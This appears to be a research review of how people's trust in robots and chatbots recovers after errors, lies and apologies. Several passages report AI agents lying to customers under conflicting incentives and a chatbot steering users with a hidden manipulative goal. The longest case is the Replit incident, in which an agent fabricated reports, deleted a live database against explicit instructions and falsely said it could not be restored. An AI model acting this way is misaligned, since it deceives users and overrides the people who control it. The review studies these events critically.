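Sebo and colleagues tested apologies and denials from a robot that had just broken a promise. Each of 82 people sat opposite Echo, a small humanoid robot, and competed with it at shooting asteroids in a tablet game of ten one-minute rounds. In some rounds, one player received a power-up that could either blast every asteroid on the screen or immobilise the opponent's spaceship for 15 seconds. People earned about 90 points on average when they blasted the asteroids and about 58 when they immobilised Echo, so they usually gave up points by immobilising it.

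Before round 3, Echo promised not to immobilise the player, but it broke that promise during the round. About half the players heard it exclaim "Oh no! I hit the wrong button!" and the rest heard "Yes! You're immobilized!" After the round, Echo either apologised and said it wouldn't happen again, or denied pushing the button. In round 4 the player received a power-up and could retaliate.

| Echo's account | Echo's response | Players who retaliated | Trust afterwards (1 to 7) |
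| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A slip | Apology | 14% | 3.54 |
| A slip | Denial | 29% | 2.73 |
| Intended | Apology | 30% | 2.88 |
| Intended | Denial | 60% | About 3.2 |

(Sebo and colleagues plot the last trust score without printing it, but their other averages imply a value of about 3.2.)

Overall, 45% of players retaliated when Echo had seemed to act on purpose, and 21% did when it had claimed a slip. Players also retaliated more after denials (44%) than after apologies (22%). Both differences were significant. Among the individual groups, the one with a 60% retaliation rate differed significantly from those with 14% and 29%, and just missed significance against the one with 30% (p = 0.057). No other pair of groups differed significantly. With only about 20 people in each group and six possible comparisons, only the difference between 14% and 60% would remain significant after a strict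 correction for multiple tests.

A questionnaire after the game measured players' trust in Echo. Players who heard about a slip and then an apology trusted Echo significantly more than those who heard about a slip and then a denial (p = 0.007), and more than those who heard about an intended act and then an apology (p = 0.042). The other comparisons were not significant.

Echo's program had fixed its move in advance, so it did the same thing to every player and never hit a wrong button. Its claim to have slipped was therefore always false, but players who heard it were still about half as likely to retaliate in the next round. Echo later used its power-ups the same way in every group, so it behaved no better toward these players, and any extra trust the claim produced was unearned.

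Emotional expression may account for some of this. The robot that claimed a slip sounded dismayed, while the one that admitted to a deliberate act sounded delighted. Cooperative and competitive faces, respectively, showed roughly the same reactions after exploiting people in de Melo's games. Echo never claimed a slip cheerfully or admitted to a deliberate act in a neutral tone, so the experiment can't separate the effect of what it claimed from the effect of the feeling it expressed.

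### Why the denial backfired

The retaliation figures don't fit the finding about people. After a breach that looked deliberate, twice as many players retaliated when Echo denied it as when it apologised. An obvious explanation is that the denial was absurd, because players had just heard Echo cheer, whereas the accountant's accuser had only hearsay.

However, Sebo and colleagues point out that players who heard the cheer and the denial agreed less strongly that Echo had lied to them (5.05 out of 7) than those who heard the cheer and the apology (6.50). This counts against the explanation, though not decisively, because Echo explicitly said in the apology that it had made a promise and broken it, which may have influenced how people answered a question about lying.

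Timing probably matters too, because players could retaliate soon after the denial but rated their trust only after seven more rounds without another broken promise. Sebo and colleagues suggest that retaliation was a gut reaction and that the questionnaire ratings were more considered. Similarly, the accountant's exposed denial hurt her chances of being hired but not her rating for integrity. A questionnaire alone could therefore miss some of the damage from a false denial.

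The effect of Echo's account of the breach soon faded. Players had two more chances to immobilise it, in rounds 6 and 9. Judging from the published averages, they took about 19% of those chances if Echo had seemed to act on purpose and 21% if it had claimed a slip. But Echo kept its promise after round 3, so this shows only that people forgive a single breach when the robot then keeps its word. They might react very differently if it claimed to have pressed the wrong button a second time.

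The study also had no group in which Echo stayed silent about what it had done, so its results cannot show whether the apologies calmed people down or the denials provoked them.

The players' own promises may also have restrained them. Of the 20 people who said they had promised not to immobilise Echo, 90% never did, compared with 52% of the others. Sebo and colleagues suggest that these people may already have been more trusting. But if the promise itself restrained them, a designer could protect a machine from retaliation by having it first ask users for a commitment.

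### Calling a choice a mistake

Machines can also harm people through deliberate trade-offs, without any lie or selfish motive. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*. Each of 44 students went on two simulated military missions, following a partner who was supposed to detect explosives. The partner was a four-legged robot for half the students and a human soldier for the other half.

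In each mission, an explosion went off a few metres ahead. The partner later explained it in one of two ways. In one mission it said its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive, and in the other it said it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Students rated the partner from 1 to 5 just after the explosion and again after the explanation:

| Rating | Weak sensor | Chosen risk |
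| --- | --- | --- |
| Ability | 2.4, then 3.0 | 2.4, then 2.8 |
| Concern for the student's welfare | 3.1, then 3.8 | 3.2, then 2.7 |
| Integrity | 3.0, then 3.8 | 3.1, then 3.2 |

Blaming the sensor brought the ratings for concern and integrity back to roughly where they had been before the explosion. Admitting to a choice barely changed the integrity rating and lowered the concern rating further.

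The ability ratings are more surprising, because students rated the partner's ability higher once they knew its sensor was weak, even though a weak sensor will presumably miss other explosives too. Perhaps any explanation reassured them. Every student heard an explanation in each mission, so the experiment can't show how far ratings would have recovered without one.

Kox and colleagues found no difference between the robot and the human, although with groups of 22 they could easily have missed a modest one. Neither explanation included an expression of regret. The results suggest that a company whose machine trades safety for speed would gain trust by having it blame the equipment. But the honest explanation is more useful, because a user who hears it can ask for the slower route.

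Other experiments with robots have had mixed results on whether denial is the better response to an integrity violation. Kox and colleagues cite studies that found it was and one that found the opposite. Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf tested apologies, denials and compensation after both kinds of violation, and in both cases denial made people more uncomfortable than the other two.

A human-like design doesn't necessarily help. In one of the warehouse experiments that Esterwood describes, people judged a human-like robot to have less integrity than a machine-like one when both offered the same apology, denial or promise.

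### Apologising without admitting the lie

Rogers, Webber and Howard (2023), in *Lying About Lying*, tested apologies for an outright lie. They recruited 341 people online and 20 in person for a driving simulation in which each participant was rushing a friend to hospital. A robotic assistant warned of police ahead and advised them to keep to the speed limit. There were no police. When participants asked why it had given them false information, the assistant gave one of five written replies:

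- It apologised for deceiving them.
- It apologised in emotional language and asked them to forgive the deception.
- It apologised and explained that it had lied to stop them driving recklessly while upset.
- It said only that it was sorry, without mentioning the lie.
- It said they had arrived, with no apology.

None of the replies fully restored trust. The bare "sorry" restored the most, more than any of the three apologies that admitted the lie. Among those three, the one with an explanation restored the most.

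Rogers and colleagues think people tend to assume that a machine gives false information because it has malfunctioned. A bare apology doesn't correct that assumption, so people treat an integrity violation as a competence violation. The driving assistant produced this effect just by leaving information out, while Echo had to make up a story about a wrong button.

*AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve possible components of an apology, including taking responsibility, explaining what happened, expressing regret and offering to put things right. It argues that a good apology gives people information they can use to adjust their trust. The reply that worked best contained little more than the word "sorry", and it worked better because it withheld the most important piece of that information.

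All five versions of the assistant had told the same lie, so lower trust after an admission may have been closer to what the assistant deserved. The extra trust it gained from an apology without an admission was unearned, and a developer who tuned apologies to maximise trust would end up with an assistant that doesn't confess.

The emotional reply is the closest thing to a test of expressed regret after a lie. As a way of admitting the lie, it restored less trust than the explanation did. But participants read it as text, after a single lie in an imaginary emergency, and then filled in a questionnaire. The lie was also meant to keep them safe. Rogers's (2024) dissertation, *What Happens When a Robot Lies to You?*, concentrates on lies of this kind, which are supposed to benefit the person who hears them. People might be much less forgiving of an assistant that lied to make money for its operator.

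*A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (Pak and Rovira, 2023) offers a possible explanation for these results by treating trust repair as a form of persuasion. An explanation gives people something to think about, and if it convinces them, the effect should last. An emotional appeal with little information mainly works on people who are distracted or not motivated to think it through. Its effect should be brief and should weaken each time the machine repeats it.

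The theory fits the success of the explanation. It may also fit the success of the bare "sorry", because Pak and Rovira allow for people to supply an explanation of their own. In their example, a self-driving car swerves and apologises without saying why, but the passenger can see the pothole it avoided. They expect people to do this rarely because it takes attention and effort. The drivers in the simulation may have done something similar with almost no effort, by wrongly assuming a malfunction.

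Pak and Rovira's predictions about how long trust repairs last come from research on persuasion in general. If the predictions hold for machines, warm apologies would do the most harm in short encounters and lose their effect on regular users. The studies of the promise-breaking robot and the driving assistant didn't test this, since each machine deceived people only once.

### Information that people never receive

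Withheld information is harder to study because people may not notice anything wrong. A customer who never hears about the cheaper option doesn't know there is anything to forgive. No published experiment from 2024 to 2026 appears to have tested whether a machine can repair trust after people find out that it withheld something. None appears to have tested a facial or vocal display of regret after people discover a machine's lie, either. The sad-faced robot dog that Naderi and colleagues studied had made honest mistakes.

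Some experiments show how much people trust a machine while it is still hiding something. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), participants exchanged messages with two partners for seven days without knowing that one was a language model. Both partners followed instructions modelled on romance scams. In the exit survey, participants trusted the language model more than the human. When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. They had evidently noticed some clues, but these hadn't stopped them from trusting it. The study didn't include an apology from the model.

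People object strongly to concealment when they know about it. AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024) describes a survey in which people read short stories about deceptive robots. They disapproved most of a cleaning robot that filmed its surroundings without telling anyone, and they also disliked a robot that pretended to feel pain. These results might not mean that people would reject a machine's feigned regret, because the stories made the deception plain, which a real machine wouldn't do, and opinions about a story may not predict behaviour. Rosero, one of the researchers, expects in-person or simulated encounters to reveal more.

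*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) suggests that AI agents can deceive even when their designers don't intend it. In a simulation, agents built on 18 models dealt with customers, also played by language models, who were entitled to something. When the agents' incentives conflicted with the customer's interests, the agents lied in about a quarter of cases without being told to. Instructions to deceive raised this to about 69%.

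The customers' initial trust made little difference to how often the agents lied, but customers who started out more trusting lost more trust afterwards. If people behave the same way, an expressive machine that wins more trust at the start could also lose more of it when people find out it lied. The customers were simulated, though, and the paper warns against treating the results as estimates of human trust.

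In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask a chatbot for advice without knowing that it had a harmful objective. For example, a chatbot asked about managing money might nudge the person towards risky decisions. The chatbot could use flattery and other emotional tactics, and it backed off when people resisted.

Half the participants saw an ordinary chat window. The other half saw a warning after the chatbot's third reply, followed by labels that marked its manipulative messages and explained what it might be trying to achieve. People who saw the labels moved 78% less towards the belief the chatbot was promoting. They also rated it less ethical, less reliable and less well-intentioned. The chatbot had the same instructions in both groups, so much of the trust it won in the ordinary window depended on people not knowing its aim.

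The researchers told everyone what the chatbot had been trying to do only after the conversation was over, so the chatbot couldn't apologise, explain or deny anything.

The labels worked partly because the software could read the chatbot's plan before each reply. A product that had to protect users from someone else's chatbot would have only the text of the conversation. Smith and colleagues tried labeling 100 replies from the text alone. Two human readers agreed only moderately about which tactics the chatbot had used, and an AI classifier agreed with them barely more often than chance.

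## Chatbots that apologise or speak with feeling

Chatbots built on language models apologise often, mostly in plain text. They say sorry when a user points out a mistake, when they refuse a request, and sometimes for being a language model. A chatbot loses nothing by apologising, so users should learn little from these apologies. There is more detailed research on which apologies people like than on whether an apology makes them rely on the chatbot's next answer.

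### Which apology people prefer

Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, showed 162 people text conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user called Alice. The chatbot gave her the wrong time for a reservation, invented an academic reference, or suggested nursing and teaching after she said she liked solving problems and working in teams. Alice objected each time. Participants then chose which of two possible apologies they preferred.

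The chatbots expressed emotion only through their wording. A rote apology was just "I'm sorry", followed by the corrected answer. An explanatory apology added the cause of the mistake, such as overlooking the time zone. An empathic apology began with "I'm so sorry" and described the trouble the mistake might have caused.

| Mistake | What people preferred |
| --- | --- |
| Wrong reservation time | Explanatory over empathic, and both over rote |
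| Invented reference | No significant preference |
| Biased career advice | Empathic over both of the others |

The explanatory apology attributed the biased advice to stereotypes in the chatbot's training data, and some participants thought this shifted the blame. Across all three mistakes, about 12% of people who rejected an explanatory apology complained that it made excuses or shifted blame.

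The explanation for the invented reference was more awkward, because the chatbot said it generates answers from patterns in its training data "without real-time verification" and then offered Alice another reference. Anyone who took the explanation seriously would have checked that one too. An apology can therefore be useful because it makes people trust the chatbot less, but in a study of preferences that loss of trust would count against the apology.

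The study measured which apologies participants preferred, not whether an apology restored trust in the chatbot. Participants chose what someone else should hear, and both options always included an apology, so the study can't show whether any apology worked better than a bare correction. Every conversation also ended with a satisfactory answer and Alice's thanks.

Ashktorab and colleagues asked whether people would trust the chatbot to be right next time after each kind of mistake, but they didn't ask this for each kind of apology. People were more willing to trust it after it got a reservation time wrong than after it invented a reference or gave biased advice.

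People who enjoyed chatting with chatbots were more likely to choose empathic apologies. More surprisingly, so were people who thought chatbots had less ability to think, plan or understand feelings. But in Esterwood and Robert's warehouse experiment, apologies did more to protect trust among people who thought the robot could feel. Both results could be right, because someone can like a considerate reply without believing there is any feeling behind it or that the next answer will be better.

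People may also discount a machine's apology because it comes from a machine. In *How warm-versus competent-toned AI apologies affect trust and forgiveness*, Lim, Hong and Schneider (2025) had 464 people judge written apologies for a corporate crisis. Participants found AI-written apologies less sincere than human-written ones and reacted to them with more negative emotion. But the apologies were for a company's failings, not a chatbot's own mistake, so people may have disliked the company for having a machine apologise on its behalf.

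### When a chatbot corrects itself

Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, measured people's trust after they talked to a chatbot that gave them false health information. The chatbot, Drew, had a still picture as its avatar and expressed friendliness only in words. It made small talk about things like favourite foods, then claimed that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who can't fall asleep should stay in bed.

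After more small talk, a correction came from Drew, from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or from a web page. Participants used seven-point scales to rate their belief in the false claim before and after the correction, and to rate Drew at the end.

| Source of the correction | Fall in belief | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
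| Web page | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

The three corrections did not differ significantly in how much they changed people's beliefs. People found Drew significantly more trustworthy when it corrected itself than when Dr. Kerry (p = 0.032) or the web page (p = 0.022) corrected it.

Sen and Lee recruited 120 people, 40 for each group, but their main tests imply that they analysed only 102. They don't explain what happened to the other 18. The correlations they report fit group sizes of 33 for Drew, 33 for Dr. Kerry and 36 for the web page. The losses are fairly even, so they probably don't account for the whole result, but groups this small leave a lot of uncertainty about the size of the effect.

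Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction preserved Drew's credibility while the other corrections damaged it. Their data can't show this, because nobody rated Drew's trustworthiness before learning of the error. Trust may have fallen in all three groups, but by less when Drew corrected itself. People in the self-correction group also talked again with a chatbot they already liked, which could have raised their ratings.

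There is a good case that the extra trust was earned. If a chatbot gets 10 out of 100 health claims wrong, users are left with two false claims if it later corrects eight, but nine if it corrects only one. Someone who sees a chatbot correct itself has some reason to think it is the more careful kind. Correcting an error is also something the chatbot does, not just a way of expressing itself.

Drew did not detect its own mistake, because the researchers had planned both the false claim and the correction. Drew made the same kind of mistake in every group. One participant nevertheless thought that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong", and another said that a little misinformation "makes the bot feel more real". Both were being generous, since one planned correction is no evidence that Drew had learned anything or would be right next time.

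When Dr. Kerry made the correction, one participant reached the much harsher conclusion that Drew had been friendly to cover up a wish to lie. This person saw an integrity violation, whereas the participants who praised Drew's self-correction saw a competence violation. Drew had done nothing to justify either conclusion about its motives.

In a real product, the extra trust is earned if the chatbot corrects itself after checking its earlier answers, but not if it does so whenever a user objects. Sen and Lee cite a 2024 study in which agents that corrected their own errors seemed more human-like and capable than agents that made none. This gives companies a perverse incentive to have a chatbot make small mistakes so it can fix them.

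Sen and Lee also found that people who had told Drew more about themselves changed their belief more when Drew corrected itself (a correlation of 0.38). They found no such link when the correction came from elsewhere. They report that a regression for Drew's group, using four ratings of the conversation and the relationship, explains 82.5% of the variation in belief change. That figure is hard to reconcile with the modest correlation. The published figures are consistent with a regression with no constant term, where the percentage explained counts the average change as well as differences between people. On the usual measure, the ratings would explain about 30%.

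Based on this, Sen and Lee recommend building rapport so that people will take a chatbot's corrections seriously. But rapport may also make the chatbot's errors more convincing. One participant said Drew had seemed credible "probably because he was so pleasant".

### Warm wording and wrong answers

People can rely too much on a friendly chatbot without noticing that it has made a mistake. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that suggested three right answers and three wrong ones. The questions were hard enough to mislead real chatbots. One was which non-primate animals were the first to show that they recognised themselves in a mirror.

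Some participants had a neutral chatbot, while others had a warm one that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis and emotional language. The researchers rewrote the neutral answers to make the warm ones and kept the suggested answers the same, so the experiment directly tests unearned reliance. Participants could also search the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

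Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked the answers, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect. Checking seemed to be mainly a personal habit, as 82 people visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 didn't visit any.

People were significantly more likely to agree with the warm chatbot when it was wrong (p = 0.030). For a typical participant, the published estimates work out as follows:

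| Chatbot's answer | Agreed with neutral chatbot | Agreed with warm chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 75% | 85% |
| Wrong | 35% | 53% |

Yazan and colleagues emphasise the effect for wrong answers because the effect for right ones just missed significance (p = 0.057). But the two effects are almost the same size in log-odds, 0.72 for wrong answers and 0.66 for right ones. Warmth probably made people more likely to agree with the chatbot in general, which does harm only when the chatbot is wrong.

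I'd treat the size of the effect with caution. When Yazan and colleagues analysed all the answers together, the effect of warmth on agreement wasn't significant (p = 0.077). Warmth also didn't significantly reduce the number of questions people got right when the chatbot was wrong, possibly because some people who rejected its wrong answer chose another wrong one.

However, the analysis may understate the effect. It adjusts for how much people trusted chatbots in general, which the researchers measured only after the task. If the warm chatbot raised that trust, the adjustment would remove part of its effect.

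Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining how they decided whether to trust it, and four of them saw it as a drawback. One complained that it was often wrong despite being so cheerful. Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth affects people without their noticing. This fits the results, although people may not have thought the warmth worth mentioning.

The experiment didn't test forgiveness, because participants weren't told which answers were wrong before moving on to the next question. Yazan and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which people forgave a chatbot's errors more readily when it was more human-like. Together, the findings suggest that the same friendly style could increase reliance both before and after people discover a mistake, but no experiment here followed people through both stages.

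### Human-like design without more trust

A much larger experiment found that making a chatbot more human-like didn't increase trust. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States chat by text with a chatbot about everyday topics such as food. The most human-like version had a person's name, a human emoji and varying response times, and wrote in a warm, empathetic and informal style. The least human-like version had a robot emoji and a neutral, factual tone.

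Afterwards, participants decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot, with real incentives. They rated the most human-like version as more human and sent it more messages, but entrusted almost exactly the same number of points to both versions (a standardised difference of 0.002). The researchers could rule out anything larger than a small effect.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the results from Yazan and colleagues. Whether people hand over points depends on what they expect the chatbot to do with them, while whether they accept an answer depends on whether they think it is correct. A few minutes of chat about dinner gives people little information about either. In Yazan's experiment, the friendly wording came with the answer that people had to accept or reject. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also found that the human-like version didn't seem more competent or intelligent,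 which could explain why people didn't trust it more.

The averages might hide differences between countries. Human-like design raised self-reported trust in Brazil, while in Japan trust fell when the chatbot had human-like features but a factual tone. However, the researchers compared three versions with the plainest one on six outcomes in each of six countries, and about five of those 108 comparisons would be significant by chance alone. The researchers describe these results as exploratory, and the evidence is too weak to say that an expressive chatbot would gain trust in one country and lose it in another.

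Nothing went wrong in these conversations, so people had nothing to forgive. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also warn that their findings may not apply when people ask for medical or financial advice, where misplaced trust would do more damage.

Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, studied how 1,256 people responded to financial advice from a chatbot. They gave the chatbot different human-like features, none of which was a changing facial expression. The more human-like people thought the chatbot was, the more they trusted it, and those who trusted it more saw less risk in its advice. But people with a lot of financial knowledge saw more risk when the chatbot was more human-like.

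If so, the people least able to spot bad advice may be the most easily reassured by a chatbot's human-like manner. But this analysis relates people's ratings of the chatbot to one another, which is weaker evidence than a comparison between randomly assigned designs. People who already trusted the chatbot may have rated it as more human-like because they trusted it.

### When friendliness looks like a tactic

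Warmth can also reduce trust. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss driverless cars with a text chatbot. The chatbot either kept to a balanced position or moved towards the user's opinion, and it either praised the user or stayed neutral in tone. Moving towards the user's opinion made the chatbot seem less authentic and reduced trust when it praised the user, but had the opposite effects when its tone was neutral.

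Praise therefore made the chatbot's behaviour easier to notice, while a neutral tone hid it. The experiment involved opinions rather than errors, but something similar could happen with apologies. A chatbot that apologises and changes its answer whenever a user objects will sometimes abandon a correct answer. If the result carries over, users might notice this when the apology is effusive but mistake it for honest reconsideration when the apology is calm. Removing a chatbot's emotional language would then not be enough to prevent unearned trust.

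People seem to especially dislike chatbots that claim intimacy. In *CompanionSim* (2026), people in the United States rated examples of chatbot behaviour. When a chatbot claimed to have a relationship with the user, they liked it less and had less trust in it, both emotionally and in its ability. They also trusted a chatbot's ability somewhat less when it described itself as an AI. Frequent users of AI gave higher ratings for both kinds of trust.

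These experiments don't show that more feeling always produces more trust. "Amazing question!" seems to have helped a chatbot win agreement, but praise backfired when the chatbot also changed its mind to please. People may respond more to what they think the emotion is for than to how much of it there is, as reverse appraisal predicts.

### Adding a voice or a face

The experiments above used text, so they can't show what a moving face would add. *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared spoken conversations with and without a moving face. Only ten people took part, all with some psychological training. Each played a stressed first-year student and talked with four versions of a support chatbot for five to seven minutes each.

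| Average rating out of 10 | Voice only | Voice and face |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust | 7.5 | 7.05 |
| Quality of conversation | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| How well it addressed their concerns | 8.15 | 7.2 |

The face didn't help on any of these measures, but with ten people the differences could easily be due to chance. In the two of the four versions that used the same general-purpose chatbot, adding a face also meant switching software, from ChatGPT's voice mode to an animated character from the company Soul Machines.

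The interviews suggest that people differ in how they respond to a chatbot's face. One participant found a friendly face easier to talk to, while another was distressed when it showed negative expressions. A third liked having only a voice because it left room to imagine someone they trusted. The second participant's distress suggests that a sad face meant to show remorse could upset a user who is already struggling. But the chatbots made no noticeable errors in this study, so it can't show how people would respond to a face after a mistake.

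Older animated agents give more reason to think that a face matters, at least for how caring an agent seems. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026), a review of empathy in robots and virtual characters, describes a 2019 system called M-Path whose facial expressions were enough to convey basic empathy. Adding expressive language made no significant difference. But an agent that seems caring doesn't necessarily seem reliable. *A Feasibility Study on Usability and Trust among Population Groups* (2025) reports that, for a medical avatar built on a language model, the written answer at the bottom of the screen contributed most to trust and the avatar's hospital uniform contributed least.

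We found no experiment in which a language-model avatar makes an error or deceives someone and then shows different facial expressions to different users. The closest is still the study of the sad-faced robot dog, which had no comparison group. So we have no direct evidence on whether an avatar that winces while correcting itself keeps more trust than one that gives the same correction with a blank face.

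Criminal Law Library Blog's *Articles Tagged with AI Literacy* describes an August 2026 report on Drexel University research published in *Science Robotics*. The research suggests that people may treat an expressive humanoid robot's mistake more as a social offence than as a technical fault. If people react to avatars the same way, an expressive face could make a failure feel worse before any show of regret can repair it.

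A study could adapt Yazan and colleagues' method to find out. Participants would learn after each question whether the avatar had been right. When it had been wrong, it would give the same spoken correction with either a regretful or a neutral face. The browser record would show who checked its next answer. If the avatar made mistakes on several questions, the study would also show whether people stop responding to the regret.

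## What users of deployed systems do after a failure

People who return to a product after it fails may have forgiven it, but habit, attachment or a lack of alternatives could also explain their return. Evidence from real products can show what people did next but rarely shows why. Almost none of it compares an emotionally expressive system with a plain one that failed in the same way.

### Uber's emails to late riders

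In 2017, Halperin and colleagues, three of whom worked for Uber at the time, ran the largest field test of apologies, on 1.5 million of the company's riders in six large markets. It did not involve a chatbot or a face. Riders entered the experiment when a trip took much longer than the app had predicted, usually by at least 10 to 15 minutes. An hour later, Uber sent them an apology, a $5 coupon, both or neither. The researchers then tracked their spending for 84 days.

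Uber tried three apology emails. The basic one included the line "we hate that your latest trip fell short". In another, Uber admitted that the bad estimate was its fault, and in a third it said it was working hard to make arrival times reliable. None contained the word "sorry". The table shows how each email changed riders' spending compared with sending nothing, after subtracting the value of any coupons they used.

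| Email | First 7 days | All 84 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic apology | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Admission of fault | +0.6% | −0.6% |
| Promise to do better | −0.2% | −1.4% |
| Coupon only | +1.5% | +0.8% |
| Coupon and basic apology | +1.5% | +0.9% |
| Coupon and admission of fault | +1.3% | +1.1% |
| Coupon and promise | +0.8% | −0.6% |

The standard errors are between 0.5 and 0.8 percentage points, so many of these effects could be zero. The clearest results are the two first-week gains of 1.5%. A coupon did as well without the basic apology as with it, and none of the apologies had a significant effect in the first week without a coupon. Even the coupon's effect was small compared with the damage. In a separate analysis, riders who had a very late trip spent 5% to 10% less than similar riders who arrived on time.

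The advantage of coupons over apologies depends partly on statistical adjustment for slight differences in the mix of new and established riders in each group. Before adjustment, riders spent an average of $45.75 in the first week after an apology alone, $45.74 after a coupon alone and $45.42 after no email. Even without adjustment, though, more riders returned after a coupon. In the week after the late trip, 68.0% of those who got only a coupon took another Uber, compared with 67.2% of those who got only an apology and 67.4% of those who got no email.

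The theory of costly apologies predicts that coupons will work better than words, but they may also do so just because people take more rides when rides are cheaper. To test this, Halperin and colleagues compared their coupon with a $5 coupon that Uber had sent at random times. Net spending was about 8% lower with the randomly timed coupon, which suggests that it matters whether the money follows a failure. But riders could use the random coupon several times within a week, and each use reduced net spending, so the two offers weren't equivalent. In an independent experiment at Via, another ride-sharing company, a coupon raised net spending after a bad ride but not at a random time, and words alone had no significant effect.

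An apology may work better when customers give up nothing by forgiving. Halperin and colleagues cite an experiment on an auction website in which an apology persuaded more customers to change a bad rating than an offer of money. They point out that customers give up almost nothing by changing a rating, and that the money may have looked like a bribe.

Most riders probably never read Uber's apology, because only about 30% of the emails were opened. If the subject line alone had no effect, the effect on people who read the email would be about three times what the table shows. The first-week data would then be consistent with the basic apology raising readers' spending by up to 6%, which is enough to matter. By day 84, that upper limit is close to zero.

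Some riders had a second or third late trip during the experiment, and Uber randomly chose which of them would get another apology. The first apology with a coupon raised spending by about 2% in the short term, while the second had no significant effect. After a third late trip, riders who received a third apology with a coupon spent less over the next week than those who had received only two. They also took fewer rides, so the cost of the coupon doesn't explain the drop in spending. A third apology without a coupon made no significant difference.

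Sending no apology worked better than sending another, but only for riders who had already received two. This fits the theory that an apology can backfire by implying a promise, especially since the repeated emails seem to have been the ones that promised better arrival times. A chatbot that says it will be more careful after every mistake makes the same sort of promise. But Uber's riders received an email from a company, and they might respond differently to a voice or face that showed regret when the failure happened.

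### A coding agent that "panicked"

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was using an AI agent from Replit to build an app for SaaStr, a community he founded for software businesses. Replit's tools let people create software by describing what they want. Gil reports in *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s Codebase During Vibecoding Session* that by the fourth day the agent was producing fake reports and inventing people. On the seventh day it admitted to being "lazy and deceptive" and apologised.

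The next day the agent deleted the app's live database, although Lemkin had told it not to change anything. SaaStr reports that the agent had ignored eleven warnings in capital letters, and that the deletion wiped out 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. The agent's apology on day seven evidently did not mean it would behave better.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote "I panicked instead of thinking", according to Futurism's *Oops, AI Did It Again*. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* quotes another line from the agent, "I violated your explicit trust and instructions". The agent expressed strong remorse, but it also falsely told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database. He tried anyway and got his data back. If he had taken the remorse as a sign that the agent was now reliable, he might have given up.

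The "panic" was also a poor explanation, because Lemkin could not use it to prevent another deletion. Replit's account was more useful. The app had used one database for both testing and live data, and the agent could not access the company's instructions for restoring deleted data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised a refund and an investigation. Within 72 hours, the company announced that it would separate test databases from live ones, make restoring data easier and give the agent the missing instructions. It was also working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without it changing anything. SaaStr welcomed these measures but noted that they didn't let a user enforce a complete freeze on changes.

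Lemkin's first reaction was "I will never trust Replit again", TechSpot reported. Within days he praised the company's "mega improvements" and said he would keep using the app. In posts that SFist (2025) reproduces, he explained that he wasn't loyal to Replit or even a fan of it, but that the app still had advantages, the first being "I Know It". He had tried a competing product the day before.

His reliance therefore recovered faster than his trust, partly because of familiarity. He also became more careful about what he relied on, which was sensible given the agent's record. He told Fortune that if the same thing happened again, he would challenge the agent's statements about the database instead of believing them.

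By late 2025 he was much warmer toward the agent. In a post for SaaStr (2025), he described it as part of his team and said he had built more than ten apps that people had used over 750,000 times. He credited a newer version of the agent, which remembered his code and past decisions. He had just given a presentation at Replit, so he wasn't a detached judge. In July he had accused the agent of lying, treating the failure as an integrity violation. He now blamed his failed first attempt on an overambitious app and an agent that was "too immature", which sounds more like a competence violation.

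None of the reasons he gave for staying mentioned the agent's apology. It may still have influenced him, since people don't always know what changed their minds, and he was already calling the agent "Replie" before the deletion. We can't tell from a single case what he would have done if the agent had reported the same facts without remorse. Unlike most users, he also had a large audience and the chief executive's personal attention. According to The Stack, he never published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events.

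Incident databases can't fill this gap because they record failures, not whether users return. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* covers the deletion and the false claim about recovery, and mentions reported distrust among users, but it doesn't cover Lemkin's later use of the product.

### What people type after an answer they doubt

Conversation logs cover many more people than a case like Lemkin's. Biswas and Lin studied logs from ShareChat, a collection of conversations that people chose to share publicly, and WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from users who agreed to have them recorded. A language model classified each user's reply. "Are you sure?" counted as checking the answer, and offering a correction counted as challenging it.

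If an unsatisfactory answer makes people wary, they should question the next answer more often. Users were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question an answer if they had questioned the previous one, but much of this gap reflects differences between conversations. In the tenth of longer conversations with the most questioning, users questioned at least 71% of the answers. Biswas and Lin's estimates of the change in questioning within the same conversation ranged from a fall of 3 points to a rise of about 8, depending on the method.

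They also shuffled the order of replies within each conversation. In the real order, users were 24.6 percentage points more likely to challenge an answer if they had challenged the previous one than if they had accepted it. The gap was still 18.3 points after shuffling, so only about a quarter of the tendency to repeat a challenge depended on what had just happened.

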